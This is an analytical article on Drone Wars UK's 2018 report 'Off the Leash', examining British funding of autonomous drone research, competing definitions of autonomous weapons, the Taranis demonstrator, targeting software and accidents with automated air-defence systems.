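# "Off the Leash": Drone Wars UK's 2018 report on autonomous military drones in Britain

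## The report, its authors and its definition of an autonomous weapon

Drone Wars UK's *Off the Leash* is a 65-page study of British research into autonomous military drones. A drone here is any aircraft without a pilot on board. Britain's only armed drones in 2018, the Royal Air Force's Reapers, had crews on the ground who controlled the aircraft and decided when to fire. The study concerns possible successors that would find and attack targets without a person making that decision. When Drone Wars UK published it on 10 November 2018, the Ministry of Defence (MoD) said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". The group accused the MoD of nonetheless paying for research into the technology such weapons would need.

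### People, money and method

Drone Wars UK is a small campaigning organisation founded in 2010. Its founder, Chris Cole, is also its full-time director, according to its *The Drone Wars Team*. The group aims to limit and eventually end the use of armed drones, which it argues make governments readier to use force and less accountable for it, according to its *Our Mission, Role and Strategic Aims*.

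The report's title page lists Peter Burt, not Cole, as the only author. Burt was a part-time researcher at the group and had earlier spent six years as director of the Nuclear Information Service, which studies Britain's nuclear weapons programme. One of his reports there, a history of British nuclear weapons accidents, was called *Playing with fire*, and the chapter of *Off the Leash* on the risks of autonomous drones has almost the same title. The Foundation Open Society Institute, part of the philanthropic network that George Soros set up, funded the report. A campaign group with a settled view chose what to look for, which is a reason to check its selection and inferences, but not a reason to doubt that a contract record is genuine.

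The Independent described *Off the Leash* as a year-long study. Burt (2018) drew on open sources (strategy papers, press releases, company web pages and academic articles) and on requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which obliges public bodies to release information they hold unless an exemption applies. Burt calls the result a "peep behind the curtain" and thinks much more was probably going on than the survey found.

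Both kinds of source have limits. The Ministry of Defence (MoD)'s *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine publication for commanders and planners, warned that manufacturers often describe systems as autonomous that the British military would class as merely automated. Freedom of Information requests can only obtain information that a public body already holds. When Drone Wars UK asked for a list of British weapons that select targets automatically, the MoD replied that it held no central list. Burt instead made an illustrative table by adapting a catalogue that Heather Roff and Richard Moyes had compiled at Arizona State University. Their catalogue covers 273 deployed weapon systems with some autonomous function, some dating back to the early 1960s. Missiles are the most common type, and only nineteen entries are drones.

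The report's central claim is narrower than its title might suggest. Burt concludes that the MoD, arms companies and universities were working on technology "which would enable weaponised drones to undertake autonomous missions". He does not allege that anyone in Britain was building a finished weapon, and he states that the technology for an operational, fully autonomous lethal drone did not yet exist. Both "enable" and "autonomous missions" are broad terms. A drone that flies itself to an area and back has completed an autonomous mission even if a person fires every shot. In the chapter on policy, Burt goes further and sets the research against the MoD's "no intention" statement as though the research refuted it, but whether it does depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

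### In the loop, on a spectrum, or function by function

Burt compares several ways of sorting weapons by their autonomy. The loop model, which he takes from Human Rights Watch, classifies weapons by the part a person plays in selecting and attacking a target. If a human is in the loop, the weapon can attack only on a human command. If a human is on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while an operator watches and can override it. If the human is out of the loop, the weapon does both with no human input. The model works well for the moment of firing but leaves out earlier stages, such as the use of software to sift surveillance data for possible targets, which can shape an attack even when a person fires the weapon.

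The spectrum model places whole weapons on a scale of decreasing human control. It starts with inert systems such as the SA80, the British army's assault rifle, and moves through remotely controlled systems and automated systems, which follow programmed rules, to autonomous systems, which define their own actions within the broad bounds of their programming. Burt puts Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, among the automated systems, and BAE Systems' experimental drone Taranis among the autonomous ones, with a question mark. The scale gives a rough idea of what a weapon can do, but Burt objects that it does not address the legal and ethical questions and that the line between "automated" and "autonomous", which the MoD's own policy depends on, is not always clear.

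Burt prefers a third model, the critical-function model, which treats each function separately instead of assigning a single level of autonomy to the whole machine. A drone may take off, navigate and land by itself but still depend on a human for every decision to fire, and a label such as "remotely controlled" hides that mixture. Burt colours the functions like traffic lights: flight and maintenance are green, while detecting, recognising and tracking a target and firing the weapon are red because they bear directly on the use of force. In *Lethal and autonomous*, a later summary of the research, Burt (2019) calls intelligence gathering a "halfway house": the same camera and software can map a flood or find someone to shoot.

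Burt records an objection to this model too. Dividing a weapon into functions, most of them harmless, could make autonomy seem normal and let states develop autonomous weapons piece by piece. He accepts the risk because he believes piecemeal development is happening, and adds that no single model gives a complete picture.

### Two definitions and one drone

The definition that Burt adopts is based on the critical-function model and comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), a paper for a United Nations meeting on the subject, defines an autonomous weapon system as "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning one that can select and attack targets "without human intervention". Selecting a target includes searching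 for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. Attacking includes using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying the target.

The Ministry of Defence's 2017 publication instead defines an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system can use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to take suitable action to bring about a desired state. It can choose among alternative courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control", although humans may still be present. A system without these capabilities is automated, "programmed to logically follow a predefined set of rules", and anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do.

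Suppose an operator gives a drone an area to search and a library of radar or heat signatures for particular types of tank. The drone flies to the area and scans it. Its software compares each object with the library, and when one matches, the drone fires without anyone seeing the target first.

The drone is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, because a person chose the area and the library but the drone searched, identified, selected and attacked with no one intervening. It is only automated by the MoD's definition, because it follows a rule without understanding anyone's intent or weighing alternatives. The Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), an earlier note with almost the same wording, makes this clear by stating that an autonomous system would "in effect, be self-aware" and would match a human's understanding of a situation. A machine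 running very complex rules without that understanding should still count only as automated. The 2017 publication replaced the note but kept the definition, so a promise not to develop autonomous weapons did not cover the searching drone.

The example is plausible. In 2016 the ICRC pointed to loitering munitions, which search for targets over a wide area for long periods and then attack. It also argued that machines don't need anything like human intelligence to make decisions, since they already make decisions that people have delegated to them through programming.

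The MoD drew the line where it did for the sake of predictability. But an operator who knows the drone's rule knows only what kind of object it will fire at, not what will be in the area when it arrives. The ICRC's position paper (2026), which keeps the substance of the older definition, bases its case on this gap, arguing that the user of such a weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The MoD came close to conceding the point in 2017, when it accepted, in a passage on legal responsibility, that predictability is likely to fall as missions and surroundings become more complex.

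The broad definition also covers weapons that have been in service for decades. The ICRC regards this as an advantage, since existing weapons show which constraints make autonomy tolerable: a single task, objects rather than people as targets, limits on area and time, and a way to switch the weapon off. For Burt it creates a difficulty that he does not resolve. He writes that "truly autonomous" weapons do not yet exist, and that Phalanx falls short because humans intervene at certain points in its operation. Yet the paper from which he took his definition includes missile-defence weapons among those that already select and attack targets without human intervention. Burt never defines "truly autonomous", but he seems to mean something stricter than the ICRC's definition and looser than the MoD's. If he had kept to the ICRC's definition, he could have answered the MoD more simply by pointing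 out that weapons on British warships already met it.

### Building blocks

Burt expects drones to become the first truly autonomous weapons because engineers improve them piece by piece. A drone consists of an airframe, a payload of sensors or weapons, a control system and a communications link. Each develops separately, and new abilities tend to come from combining existing parts in new ways. Over thirty years, the American Predator went from a simple reconnaissance drone to an aircraft used to hunt and kill. Burt calls the separate technologies "building blocks" and classifies them using a scheme that Vincent Boulanin devised at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

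| Building block | Examples | State in 2018, according to Burt |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Navigation, take-off and landing, avoiding collisions | Autopilots could already fly airliners in many situations |
| Health management | Finding faults, managing power, self-repair | Self-repair was still only a concept |
| Interoperability | Sharing data, swarming, working alongside people | An American test in 2016 flew a swarm of 103 micro-drones; teaming with humans was still a concept |
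| Intelligence | Collecting and analysing sensor data | Analysis on board the drone was rudimentary |
| Use of force | Recognising and tracking targets, firing | Recognition worked for large or distinctive objects, such as tanks and ships, in uncluttered surroundings |

Such a collection becomes an autonomous weapon when no human step remains between finding a target and firing at it. Burt's example of a software upgrade only lets a remotely piloted drone fly itself. The larger step appears more plainly in the Ministry of Defence's writing. In 2011 the ministry described a drone that searches an area for a given type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises any attack. It said that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors or shared data would then be "only a small technical step". The 2017 publication repeats the example but omits the sentence about the small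 step.

Although the step is small as engineering, the 2011 note warns that testing and certifying the software would be slow and extremely expensive. The law requires an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh civilian harm against military gain, and the MoD thought both judgements particularly hard for a machine. It thought a degree of autonomous operation was probably already achievable where targets were distinctive and the surroundings uncluttered. A state could therefore remove the human quite soon, but doing so lawfully in a town would take far longer.

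Some building blocks are better evidence of intent than others. Navigation software for an armed drone can also be used in a drone that inspects pipelines, so funding it reveals little about what a ministry intends to build. Research on target recognition or fire control is stronger evidence, and this is where the critical-function model is useful.

Burt cites the MoD's 2011 forecast that drones would eventually be able to locate and attack moving targets independently, though "probably not much before 2030". He does not infer that development will move directly towards that point, or even that armed forces would want to reach it. He thinks progress is more likely to come in the separate blocks, with "a trend towards supervised autonomy", in which machines do more on their own while people monitor them. Later in the report he expects this supervision to decrease as the technology improves.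 Supervision is also a weaker safeguard than approval. Phalanx, for example, operates under overall human supervision but is designed to fire when an incoming missile leaves a human no time to respond.

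## What the funding records and university requests showed

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) runs and commissions research for the MoD. Burt reports that it spent about £14.4 million on unmanned air systems in 2015-16, 77% of it on outside contracts, and about £25.2 million on sensors.

These sums may have been forecasts rather than actual spending. Burt took them from Dstl's programme pages, and on the factsheet for a neighbouring air programme Dstl called its 2015-16 figure a "projected forecast" that might change during the year. Neither sum was a budget for armed drones. The unmanned air systems programme covered staffing, airworthiness, logistics and advice on purchases as well as autonomy, and Dstl noted that British forces used remotely piloted aircraft mostly for surveillance and reconnaissance. The sensor money paid for work on many kinds of vehicle. For comparison,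 in *Unmanned Air Vehicles and Unmanned Marine Vehicles* (2015), a written answer to Parliament, the Ministry of Defence said it had spent about £310 million on developing, buying and using unmanned systems in the previous financial year, about 0.9% of the defence budget.

Much of the contracted work went to three companies. QinetiQ, a defence technology firm, led a consortium with BAE Systems and the electronics group Thales on a contract for drone "autonomy and mission management". In a separate Dstl programme on command systems, intelligence and large-scale data, QinetiQ worked on eight of the twenty projects and BAE Systems on seven.

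### Target hand-over, swarms and competitions

Autonomous Systems Underpinning Research (ASUR), a Dstl programme that began in 2013, best shows what such contracts bought. BAE Systems led a consortium of small firms, universities and established military contractors. Their job was to develop science and technology that industry could later use to build intelligent unmanned systems for the armed forces.

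In one ASUR project, Blue Bear Systems Research and Deep Vision, a machine-perception company, worked on passing targets between drones. A high-flying drone would identify a target and pass it to a lower one, such as a nano-drone, which would track it covertly. Drones already in service could reportedly use the same design. Another project produced software to plan and manage missions for several fleets of drones at once. The demonstration version let one operator manage four missions at the same time, with help from an on-screen avatar that detected unforeseen situations and proposed solutions. The University of Bristol and BMT Defence Services built a drone that could land in a confined space by perching like a bird, using machine learning to control its shape-changing wings.

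The hand-over project is the strongest item in the funding evidence, because identifying and tracking a target are both critical functions. But Burt's description stops at tracking and mentions no weapon, and people who work in surveillance call anything they follow a "target". The swarm software left a person in charge but divided their attention among four missions, which would matter a great deal if the drones were armed. Burt had to rely on thin sources for both projects: a company web page for the first, and for the second a cached copy of the ASUR website, which had gone offline by December 2017.

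Dstl also manages the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds outside innovators through competitions. The largest competition in Burt's survey offered up to £6 million over two phases for ways to handle the growing volume of military data. Proposals had to use machine learning to free up staff, connect new sensors quickly or help people and machines work together. One result was an intelligence system on trial at RAF Wyton. Another competition offered up to £1.5 million for small power sources that could run portable robots for days with little noise or heat. Both sums are the maximum on offer, not the amount DASA paid.

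In 2016 DASA's forerunner, the Centre for Defence Enterprise, ran a competition called "Many drones make light work" for modular drones and a demonstration that one operator could command a swarm of more than 20. DASA later announced in *£2.5-million injection for drone swarms* that it had chosen a consortium led by Blue Bear, the firm from the hand-over project, to take a swarm of about 20 drones into its final stage of development. The award was DASA's largest single contract up to then. Swarm work has continued since, and in April 2026 Applied Intuition UK tested a swarm of eight drones. Janes (2026) reported that AI would control such a swarm in operations but humans would decide on any use of lethal force. The company would not give details of its contract, citing MoD restrictions.

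### Twelve universities

Between November 2017 and March 2018, Burt sent Freedom of Information requests to twelve universities with departments he thought likely to do relevant research. He asked about all projects in those departments since January 2015 with funding from the MoD (including Dstl), BAE Systems, Thales or QinetiQ.

Six universities reported funding: Imperial College nearly £1.4 million, Liverpool about £599,000, Cambridge £461,000, University College London £317,000, Cranfield £150,000 and Loughborough £105,000. Edinburgh, Sheffield, Southampton and Warwick reported no such funding in the departments Burt had named. Bristol disclosed a studentship with BAE Systems and confirmed that it had worked with the MoD and Dstl, but claimed an exemption from giving the details. Oxford had not fully answered when the report went to press.

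The awards in Burt's appendix add up to £3,029,194 for 22 projects over almost three years. Sorting them by title gives a rough idea of their subjects:

| Subject, judging by the title | Projects | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, because Imperial College withheld the title | 3 | £1,132,228 |
| Drones, unmanned or autonomous systems | 10 | £558,875 |
| Imaging and sensing | 5 | £520,003 |
| Displays and human-machine interaction | 3 | £472,088 |
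| Airflow around a frigate | 1 | £346,000 |

Less than a fifth of the money went to projects whose titles mention drones or autonomy, and some of those have little to do with weapons. Cranfield worked on generating power from hydrogen pellets, and Loughborough on keeping small drones steady in gusts. The largest project with a visible title is Liverpool's study of the turbulent air around the Type 26 frigate. It could be relevant to drones, since the same department received £120,300 to study how an unmanned aircraft could take off from a ship and land again in such air, but the turbulence also affects helicopters. The project whose title comes closest to target recognition is Cambridge's £121,483 work for Dstl on identifying vessels and their activities through turbulence.

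About £800,000, more than a quarter of the total, is listed as coming from BAE Systems. This is evidence of what an arms company wanted, and only indirect evidence of what the MoD wanted.

The three projects with withheld titles include the two largest awards in the table. Imperial College relied on an exemption for information that could harm defence, which suggests that the work was sensitive. But research on jamming or on protecting aircraft could be just as sensitive as research on weapons, so it would be a guess either to count the £1.1 million as autonomous weapons research or to leave it out.

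Burt cautions that the survey is not authoritative, that some projects may have nothing to do with drones and that he probably missed others. His summary of it for the magazine Responsible Science (2019) is less cautious. A short table there gives Liverpool's area of work as "ship-launched drones", although more than half of the university's money was for the frigate study.

The survey probably also missed relevant work. Burt's requests covered only certain departments, and in a separate reply Dstl named fourteen universities with contracts in its programme on command systems and data, including Edinburgh, Sheffield and Southampton. Sheffield's website described work with Thales on autonomous boats in a department that had reported no funding. The true figure for university research on autonomous drones could therefore be higher or lower than £3.0 million.

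### Dual use and intent

Most of this technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Hyo-sang Shin, a Cranfield engineer, worked on EuroSWARM, a European swarm project whose drones and cars carried no weapons. In Times Higher Education's *Will university researchers create ‘killer robots’?* (2018), he accepted that his research might one day become part of a lethal autonomous weapon, but argued that "any technology can be dangerous". He opposed letting drones fire autonomously.

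In the same article Stuart Parkinson of Scientists for Global Responsibility, who later advised Burt on *Off the Leash*, suggested looking at the funders when in doubt. If they are military, he said, the work will be drawn into that world. Burt's survey follows much the same rule. The frigate study shows the rule's weakness, because armed forces pay for a great deal besides weapons. The rule also misses research that the military never funded, so a list of military grants could leave out the software that matters most. Burt himself thinks that civilian companies lead in artificial intelligence (AI) and that the armed forces will adapt their products. Dstl says it works this way, using existing technology made for other purposes.

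Burt argues that dual-use technologies can still be controlled. He points out that governments regard encryption and parts of nuclear, biological and chemical science as dual-use and control them without stifling research. This is a fair answer to the claim that a ban on autonomous weapons must cripple robotics, but it does not help establish what the MoD meant to do with a particular project.

A defence ministry would pay for research on swarms, sensors and recognition whether it wanted a drone that picks and attacks its own targets, a drone that finds targets for a person to approve, or only a defence against an enemy's swarm. Evidence that could distinguish these aims would be a specification for a weapon that fires without approval, a trial in which software made the choice, or a plan to buy such a weapon. The contract titles and university replies contain nothing of that kind. They do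 show that the MoD was making an autonomous weapon easier to build later, whatever it intended at the time.

*Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities* (Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) later drew this distinction more clearly. The study, to which Burt contributed, examined thirteen institutions for the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose steering members include Drone Wars UK. Griffiths and colleagues found 65 research programmes that might feed into autonomous weapons, but wrote that no current MoD project was intended to develop a lethal autonomous weapon. Edinburgh, Southampton and Warwick, which had reported nothing to Burt, were among the institutions with military links.

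Their method was also better suited to dual-use research. They rated each project's risk and gave the highest rating only to projects that were for weaponry, targeting or tactics such as swarming, that could make weapons more automated, and that were funded by an MoD agency or a contractor with a record in military autonomy. Software for self-driving cars would rate as medium. The ratings still rely on public descriptions, which are often short, and they estimate what might happen in future. Larkham (2023), in *Students at UK Universities Are Helping Develop Killer Robots*, reported that 26% of the programmes were "directly contributing" to AI weaponry, which is a stronger claim than a risk rating can support.

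Larkham also interviewed Alba Andrés Sánchez, one of the lead authors, who said that arms companies deliberately commission research in pieces, with signal processing at one university and drone coordination at another. If she is right, no single grant would look like a weapons project, but separate grants for unrelated purposes would look the same.

### The annual list

To address this uncertainty, Burt asked the government to publish an annual report on the programmes and budgets for autonomous technology and AI research funded by the MoD, the security services and other public bodies.

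The government has not published an annual list of AI defence programmes. In August 2022 Baroness Goldie, answering in the House of Lords for the Ministry of Defence (2022), said there were "no plans at present" for one. She argued that AI would usually be one part of a larger system, so labelling and tracking every use was impractical, and that security ruled out disclosing some programmes. The nearest substitute is the Ministry of Defence's guide to its science and technology portfolio, last updated in January 2023, which describes 25 programmes. Its entries on AI and autonomy give aims and required skills but no contracts or funding amounts.

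The practical objection has some force, but the MoD had weakened it by claiming over 200 AI-related programmes in its 2022 AI strategy. When Burt asked for their titles, the Ministry of Defence (2023) admitted that it kept no central list. It had counted about 140 activities in 2019 and estimated the rest. Drone Wars UK's *MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology* (2023) found only 73 projects on the redacted list that the MoD sent with its reply.

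The titles on that list also reveal little about the projects. The list includes "Multi-Domain Integrated Swarm", but also "Antibiotics, Antibodies & Autophagy" and a virtual agent for personnel administration. It does not support Declassified UK's report that the MoD was pursuing more than 200 AI projects "to develop lethal weapons systems". By April 2025 the Ministry of Defence (2025) was claiming over 400 AI-related projects and programmes, again without naming them.

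Drone Wars UK eventually compiled its own list of 26 MoD programmes, which it believed to be the first published list of its kind. *Killing By Code* (2026) launched this dataset alongside a series of briefings on military AI companies. The first briefing, *The Datafication of War* (Croft, 2025), is about the American data-analysis company Palantir.

The dataset by Drone Wars UK (2026) gives each programme's armed service, purpose and current state where they are known. Several entries concern finding or attacking targets. Hydra, a Dstl project, produced software, trialled in 2023, to recognise enemy vehicles in drone video. SyCOIEA helps naval crews judge threats and assign weapons to them, and appears to be in use on some destroyers. Project ASGARD, for which 26 companies won contracts in early 2026, is meant to speed up the army's reconnaissance and strikes. As described, much of this software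 supports decisions that people make. The dataset is stronger evidence than anything in the 2018 university survey that AI is becoming part of the process of attack, but it is not evidence that the MoD has removed humans from the decision to fire.

The dataset also has gaps. Drone Wars UK could learn almost nothing about three programmes called Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. Some of the 26 entries overlap, so they don't represent 26 separate projects, and only two give a sum of money. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that the government's four-year investment plan includes £5 billion for military drones and over £5 billion for military AI, but nobody outside government can match those totals to the projects.

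The dataset does not cover universities, and newer evidence about them is scattered. According to Drone Wars UK, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, in July 2025 to steer its research towards military uses. Universities also took part in the army's 2026 warfighting experiment, which concentrated on drone swarms (British Army, *Strength in swarms*, 2026). Nobody has repeated Burt's request for sums from the same twelve universities, so it is not known whether the £3.0 million has grown.

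## Case studies: the Taranis drone, targeting software and past accidents

Burt's case studies give a better idea of what the machines could do, which the MoD's funding records rarely show. His strongest claim is that Taranis, an experimental stealth drone that BAE Systems built with QinetiQ, Rolls-Royce and GE Aviation, appears to have "the capacity to identify and attack targets autonomously". If he is right, a British aircraft had already flown with the technology for an autonomous weapon, as the ICRC defines it.

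### Taranis at Woomera

The Taranis project began in 2006 with a quoted cost of £124.5 million, which rose to £185 million by 2014, according to The Independent's *The Few become none*. The cost eventually passed £200 million, split equally between the Ministry of Defence (MoD) and industry. The aircraft, about the size of a Hawk training jet, first flew on 10 August 2013, for 15 minutes. The MoD announced the flight six months later in *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft* (2014), without naming the test range, which was Woomera in South Australia. AIN's *Thundering Success for Taranis UCAV Demonstrator* (2014) reported that BAE Systems described a second round of flights, in full stealth configuration, at an air show in July 2014, but that the MoD still would not let the company name the location. A third round ended in August 2015.

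The most detailed public account of the flights is AIN's *Taranis Flight Test Details Described* (2016), which reports a talk by three BAE Systems staff to the Royal Aeronautical Society. Taranis had three flight modes. In automatic mode it followed a string of waypoints, much as an airliner's autopilot does. Each waypoint carried instructions on speed, altitude, turn radius and the like, and the second test flight used 47. Manual mode was a backup for bringing the aircraft home if something went wrong. Nobody needed it, but the test pilots switched it on for 90 seconds to check that the aircraft behaved as it had in simulations.

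Autonomous mode began and ended at waypoints the team had chosen in advance. Between these waypoints, Taranis chose its own route within a box of airspace while its sensor searched for targets such as vehicles or aircraft shelters. The team also inserted "pop-up" threats, such as a surface-to-air missile system, to see whether the aircraft would steer around them. When the sensor found an object that matched preset criteria, Taranis sent an image of it to the ground station, where the mission commander approved or rejected the target. The aircraft set up its attack only after approval. It then assessed the damage and could attack again if the commander authorised it.

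The attacks were simulated. BAE Systems' *Taranis*, a leaflet from before the drone's first flight, says the mission commander verifies targets and authorises "simulated weapons release".

### A claim built on newspaper interviews

Burt's case study mentions the commander's verification of targets but not the authorisation to fire. His claim that Taranis could attack by itself rests on press reports from June 2016. Clive Marrison, BAE's programme manager for Taranis, told the Daily Express that the rules of engagement would very probably still require a human to decide on targets, but that they "could change". According to The Times, BAE was planning in case the armed forces one day wanted a drone that could strike by itself. In the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2016), a spokesperson gave the usual promise of human control but did not address whether the drone's software could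 attack unaided.

Marrison was talking about what the armed forces might want later. Drone Wars UK read him that way at the time, describing the work in *BAE Systems pushing ahead with autonomous drone targeting* as being for "future armed drones". By 2018 Burt was attributing that ability to Taranis itself. The Independent's 2014 article would have given him somewhat better support. It reported the designers' boast that Taranis could search for and destroy targets without human intervention, but also noted that the aircraft had no functioning weapons yet. Burt also quotes Lord Drayson, a former defence procurement minister, who said Taranis would have "almost no need for operator input". The ground station at Woomera held eleven people, though a test flight needs more engineers than a routine mission would.

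On the public evidence, Taranis searched for and recognised targets by itself but waited for a person's approval before attacking. That falls short of Burt's claim, but not by much, because the software handled what came before and after the approval, and the MoD had written in 2011 that removing such an approval would be only a small technical step. BAE's speakers were not allowed to discuss the third round of flights, so the public evidence doesn't establish what happened in them.

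Taranis was a demonstrator and never went into production. In 2016 AIN reported that a fourth round of flights was possible and that Britain and France were spending £120 million on a joint study of a future combat drone. The two governments had promised about $1 billion each for the next phase, with demonstrators due by 2025. Britain later chose Italy and Japan as partners for its next fighter. Grey Dynamics' *Taranis Drone* describes how lessons from Taranis carried over into that programme.

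### Predictions at RAF Wyton

Software can influence an attack long before anyone launches a weapon. Burt's example is a "predictive cognitive control system" that came out of DASA's competition on military data. The technology company Montvieux was developing it, and it was on trial in live operations at RAF Wyton, an intelligence centre in Cambridgeshire. The system uses neural networks to process several data streams at once, around the clock, and predicts future events with a stated level of confidence. It also points analysts to anomalies and areas that may be worth a closer look. Burt compares it with Project Maven, the larger American effort to identify objects in drone video.

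Much of the rest is uncertain because the MoD had not published full details and Montvieux did not answer Burt's enquiries. An official blog post had mentioned "all source text analysis", which leads Burt to suggest that the system might analyse Facebook, Twitter and similar feeds in real time. He clearly labels this as a guess, but it is a reasonable one, since Montvieux had already developed tools for analysing social media.

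Even if the guess is correct, it is only about the data fed into the system. Burt does not describe the system choosing targets. A prediction could still lead analysts to watch a particular building, and their report could later put that building on a target list, with a person involved at every stage. Burt has no evidence that this happened with any prediction from Wyton.

### Counting casualties and judging an attack

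An autonomous weapon would also need some way to decide whether an attack was lawful. Burt looks for the beginnings of one in collateral damage estimation, a method that the American military developed and that NATO uses to plan attacks. It has five steps:

1. Establish that the proposed target is a legitimate one.
2. Select suitable munitions, given the size of the target.
3. Choose how to deliver them.
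4. Study the target in more detail to refine the estimate of damage.
5. Estimate casualties and consider what timing would reduce them.

At each step planners consult tables derived from computer models, weapons tests and observations from combat. Early versions reportedly date from the bombing of Iraq in 1998. A program called FAST-CD, which its users nicknamed "Bugsplat", cut the work from hours or days to 15 to 30 minutes. The designers of a later American program said it could handle ten weapons and ten targets in milliseconds, with errors below one per cent. Faster calculation does not help if nobody knows how many people are in the building, and the method's users call it "not an exact science".

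The result determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, but not whether the attack is proportionate. Proportionality in law depends on how the expected harm to civilians compares with the expected military advantage, and the five steps estimate only the harm. If the method predicts three civilian deaths from a strike on a parked lorry and three from a strike on the headquarters directing an offensive, a commander might lawfully order the second strike but not the first. The value of either target can also change within an hour if the offensive stops.

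Burt cites two American military lawyers who think software could do part of this. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army major, calls estimating civilian harm "essentially a quantitative determination", so he thinks an autonomous weapon could probably do it. He accepts that proportionality needs a more qualitative judgement, but finds it "not inconceivable" that engineers could eventually build that in too. Until then, he would use autonomous weapons where nobody expects civilians, or within limits of area and time.

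Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College suggests that programmers could get around this difficulty by giving the weapon a conservative "maximum collateral damage threshold" for each type of military objective. The weapon would hold fire whenever its estimate exceeded the threshold. People would still make the moral judgement, but in advance, and the machine would only have to compare two numbers. But whoever sets the threshold doesn't know what the battle will look like when the weapon applies it. A cautious threshold reduces this danger but also prevents some attacks that would have been lawful.

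Burt thinks software able to weigh all the relevant factors may be possible in theory but would be extremely difficult to make. He worries more that a state will deploy a drone with inadequate software, or with none. His case study concerns American and NATO practice and offers no evidence that anyone in Britain was trying to turn damage estimates into a firing decision.

### Missiles already in service

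Burt's first appendix, a table of British weapons adapted from Roff and Moyes, contains some of the report's best evidence, although he makes little of it. The table lists fifteen systems and ticks the autonomous features of each under eight headings, such as homing, navigation and target selection. The Reaper drone has three ticks, and its Hellfire missile has two. Brimstone, an air-to-ground missile for the Typhoon and Tornado jets, has five, and the navy's submarine-launched Tomahawk cruise missile has six. The ticks don't measure how capable each feature is, but by this count the missiles on crewed jets and submarines were more autonomous than the drone.

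A note to the entries for Phalanx and for Rapier, an army air-defence missile, describes weapons that can make autonomous decisions on the use of force with a human "in the loop". But under the loop model in Burt's second chapter, the human supervising such a weapon is "on the loop".

Britain had reportedly supplied the Brimstone missile to Ukraine when Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, discussed it in The Telegraph's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*. He said that once operators assign an area, the first version of Brimstone can "go and find and kill tanks" or other vehicles there. According to Bronk, the missiles also communicate so that two do not attack the same target. He called Brimstone the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon seen in the war up to then.

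As Bronk describes it, Brimstone meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, since a person chooses the area and the missile chooses the vehicle. Unlike Taranis, it doesn't need human approval before attacking the target it has chosen, although it can search only while it is in flight, and the crew who fire it have presumably judged that the vehicles in the area are hostile. Brimstone, which appears in Burt's appendix, is therefore a better example than Taranis, his case study, of a British weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

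### Accidents with people in charge

Burt uses four accidents to show what can go wrong with automated weapons. On 24 March 2003, during the Iraq War, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed its crew. The Patriot had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the system for telling friend from foe had malfunctioned. The battery was in a mode that required human approval to fire, and the operator accepted the identification and approved the launch.

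The army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent a repeat. On 2 April another battery detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The signal was false, but the operator did not know that and brought the battery to "ready". The battery was in auto-fire mode, so once ready it could engage any threat, and it shot down a nearby US Navy F-18.

Military researchers who studied the two shootdowns blamed the operators' excessive trust in the machine and "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions without working out how operators will monitor and override them. On 3 July 1988, by contrast, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes wrongly disregarded their Aegis air-defence system, which indicated that an approaching aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. They decided that it was a combat aircraft descending to attack, and shot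 it down. It was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people on board died.

The fourth accident is the only one in which Burt describes no human decision. In 2007 a South African 35 mm anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned in automatic mode during a training exercise, killing nine soldiers and seriously injuring fourteen.

Burt explains such events with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, some combination of small faults will eventually cause a disaster, however careful the designers are. Human supervisors are part of that system, so Burt warns that supervision does not guarantee safety and can make matters worse if the operators are poorly trained, stressed or given more information than they can interpret in time.

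The MoD's assurances rest on human control, and Burt's remedy is human control over every attack, but the Tornado's crew died even though a human had control. Burt does add an important condition, that commanders must understand both the weapon and the situation in which they use it. By that standard, the approval step on Taranis is hard to assess, because its value would depend on how much the image showed, how long the commander had to look at it and how often commanders refused. Burt picked the four cases because they were accidents, so they can't show whether automation makes such mistakes more or less common overall.

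### The humanitarian case for autonomy

The Vincennes disaster can also be used to argue for autonomous weapons, because the machine's information was correct and the people misread it. Burt reports that some advocates claim faster and more accurate weapons would kill fewer civilians. Beldon (2015), an RAF officer, went further in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a prize-winning essay for the air force's journal. Beldon argued that autonomous weapons might one day be more humane than soldiers, because people in combat commit crimes out of fear, fatigue, hatred and ideology, which machines don't have. If engineers could build a machine that applied the laws of war more reliably than people do, Beldon thought it would be wrong to insist on using humans.

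His argument depends heavily on that "if". Beldon accepted that humans were still best equipped to decide on lethal force. He also noted that the roboticist Ronald Arkin, on whose work he drew, had relied mainly on human failings because the virtues of machines remained unproven. In a new introduction in 2022, Beldon held to his conclusion, citing Russian war crimes in Ukraine, but conceded that AI had developed more slowly than he had expected. The essay is therefore a reason not to rule out research permanently, but it gives much less support to a weapon that cannot yet tell a soldier from a farmer, because a machine that feels no hatred can still make that mistake.

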